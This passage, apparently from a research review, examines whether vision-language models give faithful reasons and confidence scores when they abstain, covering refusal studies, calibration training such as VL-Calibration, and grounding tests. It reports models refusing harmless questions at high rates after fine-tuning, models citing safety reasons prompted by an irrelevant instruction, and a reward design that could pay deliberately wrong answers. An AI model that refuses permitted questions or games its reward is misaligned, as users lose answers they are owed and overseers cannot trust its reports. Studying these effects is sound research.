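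- An evidence-based refusal cites missing evidence, a false premise, an unclear reference or a judgment that the image cannot support.
- A safety-based refusal describes the request as harmful or forbidden.
- A generic refusal gives neither kind of reason clearly.

The judge also flagged replies that mixed a refusal with an attempt to answer.

Each model answered the questions with no added instruction and with each of three instructions. The evidence instruction told it to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. The general instruction told it to refuse requests that "should not be answered", without saying which those were. The safety instruction told it to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest normally. This instruction was deliberately irrelevant, because all the questions were harmless. The researchers put each instruction before the question in one run and after it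 in another.

The table shows the share of questions refused, with the instruction first before and then after the question.

| Model | No instruction | Evidence | General | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% → 33.3% | 55.3% → 47.0% | 27.1% → 24.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% → 57.3% | 57.4% → 45.0% | 32.9% → 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% | 65.0% → 79.9% | 56.2% → 62.0% | 33.1% → 32.3% |

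Moving the evidence or general instruction to the end made the InternVL models refuse less and Qwen refuse more. Depending on the model and the instruction, the move changed the label for 20.9 to 32.1 percent of the questions, and many of these changes do not show up in the totals.

Most of those changes were between answering and refusing, which affected 13.7 to 23.6 percent of the questions. Among questions that a model refused both times, the published counts show that the label changed in 14 to 22 percent of cases with the evidence and general instructions, and in 30 to 33 percent with the safety instruction. Nearly all of these changes were between evidence-based and generic refusals. The model gave a reason in one position and left it out or made it vague in the other, which is less worrying than giving two incompatible reasons.

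However, the labels are too broad to separate some incompatible reasons. A reply that cites a dark image and one that rejects the question's premise both count as evidence-based, though they would lead a user to do different things. The labels also don't cover gaps in a model's knowledge, so the results cannot show whether a model confuses "I cannot see this" with "I do not know this".

The safety instruction is a small but clear example of a reason that came from the prompt. No model gave a safety reason under any other condition. With the safety instruction at the end, Qwen gave safety reasons for 22 of the 900 harmless questions. InternVL3-2B gave them for 12 questions with the instruction in each position.

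The result for the general instruction is harder to interpret. InternVL3-2B gave evidence-based refusals on 37.3 percent of the questions when this instruction came before the question, compared with 31.7 percent for the instruction that mentioned evidence. The model may have detected the missing evidence all along but refused only when an instruction allowed it to. Or it may have started to refuse and then added the most common kind of reason.

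### How much a stated reason can reveal

A stated reason is evidence of a cause only if the model gives it more often when that cause is present. Suppose a model gives darkness as its reason in 80 percent of the abstentions that darkness caused and in 20 percent of the others. If the two groups are the same size, that reason is correct 80 percent of the time it is given (80 / (80 + 20)). If a new prompt raises the two rates to 90 and 60 percent, it is correct only 60 percent of the time (90 / (90 + 60)).

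Moving an instruction does not change the image or the question, so the same evidence is still missing. If the model gives a different reason for abstaining after the move, something besides the missing evidence must have influenced the reason it gave. A user who sees only one reply cannot tell whether another wording would have produced a different reason.

A reason can change with the prompt without being false. If a photograph is dark and a leaf covers half of the moth, a model has two good reasons to abstain, and a different prompt might lead it to give the other. Some labels might also change if a model answered the same prompt twice, so a repeat run would be a useful baseline.

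If a model gives the same reason every time it abstains, such as that the image is too dark, that reason can be false. The model's stated confidence can likewise stay the same when its reasoning changes.

### Refusals that come from training

Suresh and colleagues also trained each model on 10,000 examples, using ordinary fine-tuning and three methods that learn from preferences between replies (ORPO, DPO and SimPO). The table shows refusal rates with no added instruction. Figures in brackets show the share of all replies that mixed a refusal with an attempted answer.

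| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% (1.8%) | 87.7% (27.9%) | 83.9% (33.2%) | 40.4% (2.1%) | 20.0% (2.8%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% (1.6%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 27.7% (1.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% (2.4%) | 94.9% (17.7%) | 94.2% (22.3%) | 88.7% (24.1%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

Fine-tuning and ORPO raised refusal rates to between 83.9 and 94.9 percent, but up to a third of the replies were mixed. A mixed reply might say that a photograph cannot show why some elephants have gathered, then explain that they came to drink, which a user could reasonably take as an answer.

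The share of refusals that were evidence-based rose from 62 to 71 percent before training to almost all after ordinary fine-tuning. This rise may not mean the reasons improved, because every test question was unanswerable, so a stock sentence about insufficient evidence would always count as evidence-based.

The MoHoBench ratings suggest that something like this can happen. When Zhu, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B, refusals rose from 28.9 to 98.9 percent of questions, while the average rating of the explanations fell from 6.99 to 3.10, close to the range for refusals with no explanation. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning taught the model a short formula that mentions evidence but explains little, although the two teams may have used different training examples. Training does not always lower the ratings. With DPO, InternVL2.5-2B's refusals rose from 14.3 to 89.5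 percent, while the average rating of its explanations barely changed (6.52 before and 6.75 after).

The models that Suresh and colleagues trained refused none of 176 requests to explain what was in an image, and their accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, did not clearly change. So the models had not learned to refuse everything. But a request for a description is very different from a MoHoBench question, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they lack matched answerable questions. The models may have learned to recognise the style of the unanswerable questions rather than the lack of evidence. Pairing the same question with two versions of an image, as in the test with the erased spoon, would help show which they learned.

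### Refusals that come from steering

Suresh and colleagues also steered the models towards refusing. The steering direction was the difference between a model's average hidden state on questions it had refused on its own and its average on questions it had answered. Refusal rose in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by between 1.1 and 15.1 percentage points. Steering with a random direction, or with one built from shuffled labels, did not clearly increase refusal in the two prompt conditions where the researchers tried it. Each steered model received 704 description requests and refused none of them.

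The researchers in this experiment know that steering triggered the extra refusals because they applied it themselves. Depending on the condition, 42.6 to 81.6 percent of the replies that changed from an answer to a refusal gave an evidence-based reason. That reason still fits the questions, which were unanswerable, and it could be part of the cause if steering made the model respond more strongly to missing evidence.

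Steering a model on answerable questions would be more informative, because the video would be complete and any claim of missing evidence would be false. Pramono and colleagues already have replies to such questions from their steering experiments, but they instructed their judges to assess only whether a model abstained, not why. Reading those replies would show whether they contain false claims of missing evidence.

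### Choosing the view that would settle the question

Another way to check a model's reason is to ask the model what would resolve its uncertainty. If it says the camera angle is misleading, it should be able to choose a better one. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SpatialUncertain, a set of 240 simulated indoor scenes. Because the scenes are simulated, the researchers know the true size and position of every object and can move the camera without changing anything else.

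In the occlusion test, one object partly or fully hides another, and the questions cover visibility, position, depth and size. When less than 5 percent of an object is visible, the correct answer to most questions about it is "Cannot determine", though the question of whether it is visible can still be answered.

The perspective test has 627 questions comparing the sizes of two objects of the same kind, such as two paintings. The camera is much closer to one of them, so the smaller painting may look larger, or two identical ones may look different in size. A model can give the true relation, follow the misleading appearance or abstain. A model can sometimes work out the true relation from geometric clues in the image, so abstaining is cautious but not always necessary.

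The researchers also showed each model five views and asked which would best settle the size question, so random guessing would score 20 percent. In a harder, two-stage version, the model first saw only the misleading view. It got credit either for giving the true relation or for abstaining and then choosing the best of the five views.

| Model | Abstained on hidden objects | True relation | Followed appearance | Abstained on misleading views | Chose best view when asked | Two-stage score |
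|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 15.0% | 35.6% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 26.6% | 63.5% | 8.9% | 53.7% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 61.1% | 16.7% | 70.9% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4% | 32.5% | 57.7% | 4.8% | 18.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 22.6% | 68.4% | 6.2% | 50.3% | 24.8% |

GPT-5.4 chose the best view 70.9 percent of the time when asked directly, but scored only 28.5 percent in the two-stage test. Of those 28.5 points, 15.6 came from answering with the true relation and 12.9 from abstaining and then choosing the right view. It abstained on 16.7 percent of the questions, so if the figures come from the same run, it chose the right view after about 77 percent of its abstentions. Its main weakness was that it rarely abstained, even though it could usually identify a better view.

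GPT-4o abstained more than twice as often, but by the same calculation it chose the right view after only 29 percent of its abstentions. The view was misleading in 46.8 percent of the questions it abstained on and 46.6 percent of all questions in the perspective test, so it was about as likely to abstain whether or not the view was misleading. A model like this could give the camera angle as its reason for abstaining and be right about half the time by coincidence.

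The test also included three open models, but the two-stage scores published for two of them cannot be right under the score's definition. InternVL3-8B gave the true relation 29.0 percent of the time, so its score should be at least 29.0, but the published score is zero. Qwen2.5-VL 32B gave the true relation 22.8 percent of the time, but its published score is 3.8.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and a second view

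Zhang and colleagues prompted models to check, before answering, whether there was enough visible evidence and whether the viewpoint could be misleading. The prompt raised GPT-5-mini's abstention on hidden objects from 8.4 to 30.4 percent but lowered its accuracy on answerable occlusion questions from 66.2 to 54.7 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstention rose from 49.4 to 52.7 percent and accuracy fell from 56.8 to 50.4 percent. Each check amounts to a separate yes-or-no reason that the researchers could score against the known scene, but their published results cover only the final answers.

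Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL 7B worked better on scenes held out from training. Correct abstention on hidden objects rose from 69.3 to 94.7 percent, and accuracy on answerable occlusion questions rose from 53.1 to 74.6 percent. On misleading views, the model followed appearances 58.6 percent of the time before fine-tuning and never afterward. However, the fine-tuned model gave the true relation only 13.8 percent of the time and abstained on the other 86.2 percent.

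The trained model answered 79.4 percent of the size questions correctly from undistorted views, so it had not learned to abstain on every size question. But it may have learned to abstain whenever the camera is off to one side. If so, the reason "the angle is misleading" would fit these test questions without being why the model abstained. Off-centre views that preserve the true order of sizes would help test this, because the model should answer those.

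In another experiment, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash extra help with 209 misleading views. Adding a second view from a better position raised the share of answers that gave the true relation from 25 to 51 percent. Adding a map of how far away everything was raised it only to 33 percent, and increased the share that followed appearances from 57 to 65 percent. The model would therefore have helped a user more by asking for another view than by expressing general doubt.

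### A test that crosses image quality with factual knowledge

In all these tests, the problem lies in the image or the question. To find out whether a model confuses being unable to see something clearly with not knowing a fact, researchers would need to vary the photograph and the fact independently and then score the reason the model gives.

Researchers would first have to find out what each model knows. Using checks like those in the attribution tree, they could select moth species that the model recognises in a clean photograph, then name each species and ask about its geographic range in several wordings. This would separate the species whose range the model can state from those whose range it cannot. They could then degrade each photograph in small steps and keep two versions: the last in which the model still recognises the moth and the first in which it does not.

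| Photograph | Model can state the range | Model cannot state the range |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Gives the range | Names the moth and admits not knowing its range |
| Degraded but recognisable | Gives the range | Names the moth and admits not knowing its range |
| Degraded beyond recognition | Says it cannot make out which moth it is | Says it cannot make out which moth it is |

The two replies in the last row should be the same, because a model that cannot identify the moth cannot tell whether it has learned its range. Failing to mention the missing fact is therefore not a fault.

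The prompt should invite the model to abstain and explain why, without listing possible reasons, because a prompt can suggest a reason, as happened with the safety instruction. The people or models that classify the replies should not be told which version of the photograph was used.

The middle row matters most, because there the photograph is damaged but the moth is still recognisable, and only the range is missing. Suppose a model gives the photograph as its reason for abstaining in 90 percent of the cases where it can state the range but cannot recognise the moth, and in 5 percent of the cases where the photograph is sharp but it cannot state the range. Its reasons look reliable. But if it also gives that reason in 70 percent of the middle-row cases, it is responding to visible damage rather than to what prevented an answer.

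A variant would put the moth's name in the question and show the unrecognisable photograph. The photograph would then be irrelevant, so a model that cited it as the reason for abstaining would always be wrong.

Researchers can follow up each abstention to test whether the stated reason caused it. If the stated reason is that a photograph of a moth is blurred, they can show the model the sharp photograph in half of the cases and the blurred one again in the other half. If the model answers much more often with the sharp photograph, that supports the stated reason. If a model that had already identified the moth still abstains with the sharp photograph, the blur was probably not the cause.

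### What existing studies leave unmeasured

No published study appears to run this whole test, although a little-known one may exist. Vo and colleagues come close, because they vary image quality and check what each model knows. They use the results to train probes and choose repairs, but the test would also require scoring the models' own explanations separately.

Tripathi (2026), in *VB*, crossed a small change to a photographed scene with a change to the question. In one example, the question is whether a room number is clearly visible, and the number is blocked in one photograph but not in the other. Models had to choose a reason code, such as "occlusion" or "out of frame", whenever they abstained. This design would be a good basis for scoring reasons, but Tripathi reports no accuracy for the codes. The prompt also forbids using world knowledge, so the test cannot show whether a model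 cites a problem with the image when it actually lacks a fact.

The codes could still be informative. GPT-5 abstained on 78 of the 300 scored questions, although a careful person should be able to answer each one from the photograph. Its codes for those questions would show what reasons it gave for abstaining when nothing essential was missing.

*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the MoHoBench approach to 18 models and more than 41,000 questions. It has one category for unclear images or ambiguous wording and another for missing background knowledge. The second covers details that neither the image nor general knowledge could supply, such as when a particular event took place. It therefore tests missing evidence rather than gaps in what a model has learned, such as the range of the Pale Tussock.

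On open-ended questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.75 out of 100 on the first category and 46.5 on the second, while OpenAI's older o1 scored 75.0 and 53.75. Each score is the average of how often the model refused and how well it explained itself, both measured over all the questions. A low score could therefore mean that the model rarely refused or that it refused for poor reasons.

UNK-VQA already includes reference reasons that distinguish missing visual information from missing knowledge. In the sample that Kim and colleagues used, 22.6 percent of the 5,000 unanswerable questions are labeled as having an image that lacks important information, and 23.4 percent as needing higher-level knowledge. Researchers could compare these labels with the reasons that models give, but the labels, like the knowledge questions in CertainlyUncertain, do not account for what each model has learned.

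## Training separate confidence in perception and in reasoning

A model could report the source of its doubt as two confidence scores instead of a written reason. For a blurred photograph of a familiar moth, it might give 3 out of 10 for what it sees and 9 out of 10 for the rest of the answer. For a sharp photograph of a moth whose range is little known, it might give the reverse. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) use reinforcement learning to train models to state two such scores. The model writes several replies to each question, and the training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

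### A reward for accurate confidence

The method builds on RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed for text-only models. Ordinary training of this kind gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In RLCR, the model also states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward subtracts the Brier score:

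reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Damani and colleagues show that an unbounded logarithmic penalty would not work. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knows to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

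Qwen2.5-7B was trained with RLCR on questions that require several text passages, with some of the passages removed. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1 and 63.0 percent). The gain was smaller on six other datasets, where ECE was 0.21 after RLCR, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 before any training.

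### Two confidences and one combined score

RLCR produces one number, which cannot show whether a model is unsure of the picture or of what follows from it. In VL-Calibration, the model writes a reply with five parts:

1. a description of what the image shows,
2. a visual confidence from 0 to 10,
3. its reasoning,
4. a reasoning confidence from 0 to 10,
5. the answer.

The paper's equations use that order, but the published prompt has the model give both scores at the end, after a short analysis. The model has therefore already finished reasoning when it rates its confidence in its perception.

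The training divides both scores by 10 and combines them with the harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning).

The harmonic mean of a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.6. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, which makes sense when good reasoning cannot make up for a misread picture. In a comparison on Qwen3-VL-4B, it gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.098, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary average and 0.121 for taking the lower score.

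Swapping the perception and reasoning scores leaves their harmonic mean at 0.45. The Brier penalty also stays the same, at (0.45 − 1)² ≈ 0.30 if the answer is right and 0.45² ≈ 0.20 if it is wrong. A reward based only on the combined score therefore cannot train a model to identify which part is weak. The model could even give 0.45 for both scores and receive the same reward, since their harmonic mean would still be 0.45.

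Xiao and colleagues tested this by having the model state two scores while rewarding only their combination. ECE hardly changed (0.164, compared with 0.167 for RLCR), and AUROC fell slightly.

The harmonic mean also makes the two scores hard to read as probabilities. If the model has a 0.3 chance of seeing correctly and a 0.9 chance of reasoning correctly, and both must succeed, the chance of a right answer is 0.27, but the harmonic mean is 0.45. The harmonic mean is higher than the product unless both scores are 1 or one of them is 0. So when the combined score is calibrated, at least one of the separate scores usually has to be too low. The gap between the harmonic mean and the actual chance of a right answer is smaller when wrong steps happen to lead to right answers.

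### A target for visual confidence

Training visual confidence directly requires labels for whether each description is right, but the training questions don't include them. Asking Gemini 3 Pro to judge every description would have cost about $43,200 per training run. Xiao and colleagues instead estimate the quality of a description from the model's own probabilities, which adds about 11 percent to training time.

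The estimate has two ingredients. One is how much the description depends on the image. The researchers hide 80 percent of the image at random and measure how far the probabilities of the description's tokens move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D, which is zero if they do not move at all. The other is the average entropy H of those tokens, which is low when the model strongly favours one token at each step. The visual certainty score is

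S = log D − log H.

A high score means that the model relied on the image and settled firmly on its wording.

A word can get a low S, and so count as poorly grounded, even when the image plainly supports it, because the model would have guessed the word anyway. In the description of a moth on a leaf, the model might give "grey" a probability of 0.9 and "brown" 0.1 for the bands on the wings, but 0.5 each when most of the image is hidden. D is then about 0.37 and H about 0.33, so S is about 0.12. For the leaf, it might give "green" 0.9 and "brown" 0.1, and still give "green" 0.85 when most of the image is hidden. H is the same, but D is only 0.011, so S is −3.4.

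A wrong description can also score well, because the score measures reliance on the image and decisiveness, and neither guarantees correctness. If the lighting makes a model firmly mistake the grey bands for brown, D is high and H is low. On 1,500 descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro had judged right or wrong, the score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.746. That was better than the other estimates the researchers tried, but the score is still a noisy training signal.

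The training rescales the score within each batch of replies before using it. A description with an average score gets a target of 0.5, one a standard deviation above average gets 0.73, and one a standard deviation below gets 0.27. Even if every description in a batch were perfect, the typical target would still be about 0.5. The model therefore learns to use visual confidence to rank descriptions against each other, not to state the chance that a description is right.

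The full reward is

a − 2 × (combined confidence − a)² − 0.4 × (visual confidence − target)².

The last term breaks the tie between 0.3 and 0.9. If the target is 0.3, a visual confidence of 0.3 adds no penalty, and one of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144.

Doubling the Brier penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer earn more than an honest attempt, a side effect the paper does not discuss. Leaving aside the visual term, an answer with probability p of being correct, given with confidence p, has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and one half. An answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. RLCR's guarantee that the answer most likely to be correct earns the highest expected reward therefore no longer holds for hard questions. The models do not seem to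 have learned to give wrong answers deliberately, since accuracy rose even on the hardest benchmarks.

When a reply's reward is below the average for its question, the method also penalises the least certain tokens of the description up to 10 percent more and the most certain ones up to 10 percent less.

The table shows what each step contributed on Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
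|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, reward on the combination only | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy alone | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from dependence on the image alone | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Visual target from both, with adjusted penalties | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

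Most of the drop in ECE came from giving visual confidence a target of its own. Entropy alone gave as low an ECE as entropy and image dependence together, but the combination was more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues also report that training was unstable with either one alone. Hiding 20 percent of the image instead of 80 percent raised ECE to 0.188, which was worse than RLCR with no visual target.

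### Results on thirteen benchmarks

The researchers trained the models on 12,000 problems and tested them on thirteen benchmarks. These are the averages.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Strongest earlier method | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
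| Qwen3-VL-8B | Strongest earlier method | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The paper's text gives the 8B model's starting ECE as 0.204, but the thirteen results in its table average 0.401. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from reinforcement learning in general, since RLCR, the strongest earlier method, raises accuracy by nearly as much. VL-Calibration improves on RLCR more in calibration than in accuracy, and the calibration gain appears in other models too. On InternVL3.5-4B, ECE was 0.209 with RLCR and 0.103 with VL-Calibration.

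Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematical problems with figures, and compared average confidence with and without them.

| Model | Image removed | Image present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.698 | 0.926 | 0.228 |
| RLCR | 0.532 | 0.937 | 0.405 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.218 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

This is a large improvement on a failure that has affected much bigger models. But a missing image is the easiest perceptual problem to detect, and the published averages do not separate visual confidence from reasoning confidence. Ideally, visual confidence would fall sharply when the image is missing and reasoning confidence would barely change, but a general loss of confidence would produce the same averages.

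A more direct test of visual confidence used 1,000 problems for which people judged whether the model had read the image correctly. The untrained model gave high visual confidence whether or not it had read the image correctly, while the trained model gave clearly lower visual confidence when it had misread the image. This is the best evidence in the paper that the visual confidence score reflects how well the model read the image, though the paper presents it only as a chart of the distributions. The researchers also show that the two scores often differ. When visual confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9, for example, reasoning confidence ranges from 0.1 to 1. This is weaker evidence, because two scores can differ widely without either being accurate.

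### What "reasoning confidence" leaves mixed together

Reasoning confidence covers everything after the description. If a model describes a moth correctly but rates its confidence in its reasoning 3 out of 10, the low rating may reflect missing knowledge of where the species lives or a doubtful inference from the facts it has. The user would look up the range in the first case and check the argument in the second, but the rating doesn't distinguish them. Reasoning confidence also has no training target of its own and is trained only through the combined score, so it accounts for whatever visual confidence does not.

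Recognition errors could fall under either visual or reasoning confidence, depending on when the model names the object. If the model writes "a Pale Tussock on a leaf" in its description, visual confidence covers the risk of a wrong name, but if it writes "a moth with grey bands" and names the species later, reasoning confidence covers that risk.

The benchmarks give little information about whether the method works for factual knowledge. Seven of the thirteen are sets of mathematical problems, where the figure and the question usually contain the information needed for a solution. MMMU-Pro requires much more outside knowledge, and both trained models were worse calibrated on it than on any other benchmark, although training reduced ECE from 0.474 to 0.335 for the 4B model and from 0.518 to 0.220 for the 8B model. On A-OKVQA, which asks common-sense questions about everyday photographs, the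 4B model had almost no room to improve because its ECE was already 0.022 before training. The method may still work for facts, but the evidence for it comes mostly from geometry and arithmetic.

### When the description changes and the confidence does not

Yang and colleagues also ran their replacement test on Qwen3-VL-4B after VL-Calibration training. The share of replaced descriptions that barely changed the model's confidence rose from about 40 percent to 82–90 percent, depending on the benchmark. The share for replaced reasoning rose from 18–23 percent to 34–48 percent. In the 8B model, the share for descriptions rose much less, from 64–73 percent to 70–79 percent.

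This seems damaging for a method meant to tie visual confidence to the description, but the test has two weaknesses. One is that the replacement descriptions were also accurate. A second model was told to describe the image differently while staying consistent with it and keeping the same answer. If one accurate description of a moth replaces another, visual confidence should stay the same.

The comparison between the trained and untrained models is also uneven. Yang and colleagues counted a change as negligible if the two distributions of confidence differed by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model states one confidence, while the trained model states two, so they averaged the two differences. The training is meant to let one confidence change without the other, but if a new description changed visual confidence by 0.18 and did not change reasoning confidence, the average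 would be 0.09 and would count as negligible.

### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Their main measure, the Trajectory-Grounding Score, avoids both weaknesses. It comes in two forms, and "trajectory" means the text a model writes on its way to an answer. The self score is

average confidence with the model's own text visible − average confidence with that text hidden.

The pair score uses a good text and a bad one that differ by a single error:

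average confidence after the good text − average confidence after the bad text.

In the visual version of the pair score, the bad text gives a false value for one number, count, position, colour or object in the description but keeps the same reasoning and answer. A second version inserts an error in the reasoning, a third changes the answer, and the published score is the average of all three. Both scores can range from −1 to 1. A model that takes the text into account should have a clearly positive pair score.

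The table shows averages over ten benchmarks, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the scores.

| Model | ECE | Self score | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.432 | 0.043 (0.033 to 0.053) | 0.059 (0.052 to 0.066) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.013) | 0.053 (0.045 to 0.063) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.402 | 0.079 (0.065 to 0.095) | 0.084 (0.076 to 0.091) |
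| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 (−0.029 to −0.005) | 0.065 (0.050 to 0.078) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that good calibration and attention to the text are different properties, and that training for one can weaken the other. The self score fell clearly in both models, but it is a poor measure of whether a model uses its text because positive and negative changes in confidence cancel. Suppose a model answers five of ten questions correctly and states 0.5 on all of them when it cannot read its reasoning. With the reasoning visible, it states 0.9 on the five right answers and 0.1 on the five wrong ones. Its self score is zero, even though it used the text to separate right answers from wrong ones. Comparing AUROC with the text visible and hidden would have avoided this problem.

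The pair score is more informative, because the change should always go in the same direction. A single error lowered confidence by only 0.05 to 0.08 on average. Errors in the description mattered least. For the 4B model, the difference between the trained and untrained versions is too small to show that training made anything worse.

The weak response may be partly due to poor perception. The errors were subtle, changing about 1.6 percent of the words in a typical description. When InternVL3.5-8B compared pairs of descriptions with the image in view, it identified the one with the error 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If a 4B model cannot tell whether a moth has three bands or four, it has no basis for lowering its confidence when the text gives the wrong number.

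The results on two broader tests are harder to dismiss. GQA contains questions about everyday photographs, and MM-Vet tests a mix of visual skills. VL-Calibration training lowered the 8B model's pair score from 0.145 to 0.011 on GQA and from 0.053 to 0.010 on MM-Vet. Much of the calibration gain also disappeared, with the 8B model's ECE falling only from 0.338 to 0.246 on GQA and from 0.405 to 0.344 on MM-Vet. The 4B model's ECE rose from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA and from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet. The large improvement from 0.42 to 0.10 therefore does not carry over to ordinary photographs, which matter most to someone asking about a moth.

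### Could the confidence come from the image?

A defender of VL-Calibration could reply that the model doesn't need the description to estimate its confidence. The image is still available when the model writes its scores, so it might judge directly from the image whether the answer is right. In that case, ignoring the description would not be a flaw.

In their masking test, Yang and colleagues hid the model's own text from it but left the image, the question and the answer visible. This made fairly little difference to the model's reported confidence, which suggests that confidence does not depend much on the text. But we would expect the same result whether the model judged its confidence from the image or wrote 9 by default, so the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

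Research on text-only models makes the defender's reply plausible. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) looked for where information about the stated confidence appears inside a model. A probe recovered little of this information just before the answer and much more just after. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. A VLM that works the same way could evaluate how well "grey" fits both the picture of the wings and the question about them, without consulting its own description.

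Removing the images from DynaMath lowered VL-Calibration's confidence from 0.834 to 0.218, so its confidence depends on the image in some way. But the model also wrote a new description in that test, and a description that begins by noting the absence of a figure could lower confidence by itself. To test whether the image affects confidence directly, researchers could keep the original description, reasoning and answer, and replace only the image with a blank or blurred one when the model states its confidence. If confidence still fell, the image would have a direct effect. Neither team reports such a test.

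The low pair scores are a problem even if the reply is correct, because the image was available in that test too and the false description contradicted it. Xiao and colleagues define visual confidence as certainty about the description, so an error in the description should lower it even when the answer is unaffected, whereas a single confidence in the answer might reasonably stay the same. A user who reads "four grey bands" next to a visual confidence of 9 will take the number as support for the four bands, but it gives no such support if it reflects only how clear the photograph looks.

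### Learning from damaged pictures

A more direct way to teach perceptual uncertainty is to degrade an image and train the model to report lower confidence, but it is hard to decide how much lower. A calibrated model's confidence should fall as much as its accuracy does, and the drop in accuracy depends on the model and the question. If the model still recognises a Pale Tussock moth through mild blur, its confidence should hardly change.

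Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, add noise to the object a question is about and train the model to state a confidence that falls linearly as the noise increases. At 30 percent of the maximum noise, the model should state 70 percent confidence, whether or not it would be right 70 percent of the time. A second stage of training teaches it to prefer the assigned confidence c to 100 − c, which gives no guidance when c is 50 because the two are then equal.

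The method still helped somewhat. On the hardest version of POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a photograph, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.39 for Qwen2-VL and from 0.38 to 0.24 for Phi-3.5. Adding noise to the whole image did not help. But in VL-Calibration, blurring the whole image (ECE 0.105) or adding noise to it (0.110) worked nearly as well as hiding patches (0.098). VL-Calibration damages the image for a different purpose, to measure how much a description depends on it, and the model never has to state a confidence for the damaged version.

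Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, reward a model for a larger drop in confidence between a clean picture and a noisy one. They measure confidence from token probabilities, not from a number in the reply. After training, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's confidence fell about four times as much when they added noise. It also fell when they covered part of the picture or changed the viewpoint, which had hardly affected it before. But the model remained badly overconfident, and its ECE fell only from 0.65 to 0.62 on clean pictures and from 0.66 to 0.64 on noisy ones.

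Their calibration reward may be part of the reason. It adds the confidence when an answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong, so it encourages extreme confidence, as the confidence-weighted accuracy of Chandu and colleagues does.

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, rely on comparisons instead of fixed targets. The model answers each question eight times. A ranking loss applies unless every right answer has a confidence at least 0.05 above every wrong one:

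loss = max(0, 0.05 − (confidence if right − confidence if wrong)).

A second loss requires higher confidence on a clean picture than on a corrupted copy, by a margin that grows with the corruption. The model states a single confidence for the whole answer. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe damage | ECE, clean | ECE, severe damage |
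|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 61.8% | 0.323 | 0.340 |
| With clean–corrupted pairs | 62.3% | 61.2% | 0.299 | 0.314 |
| With ranking | 66.0% | 64.8% | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| With both | 64.3% | 62.4% | 0.270 | 0.294 |

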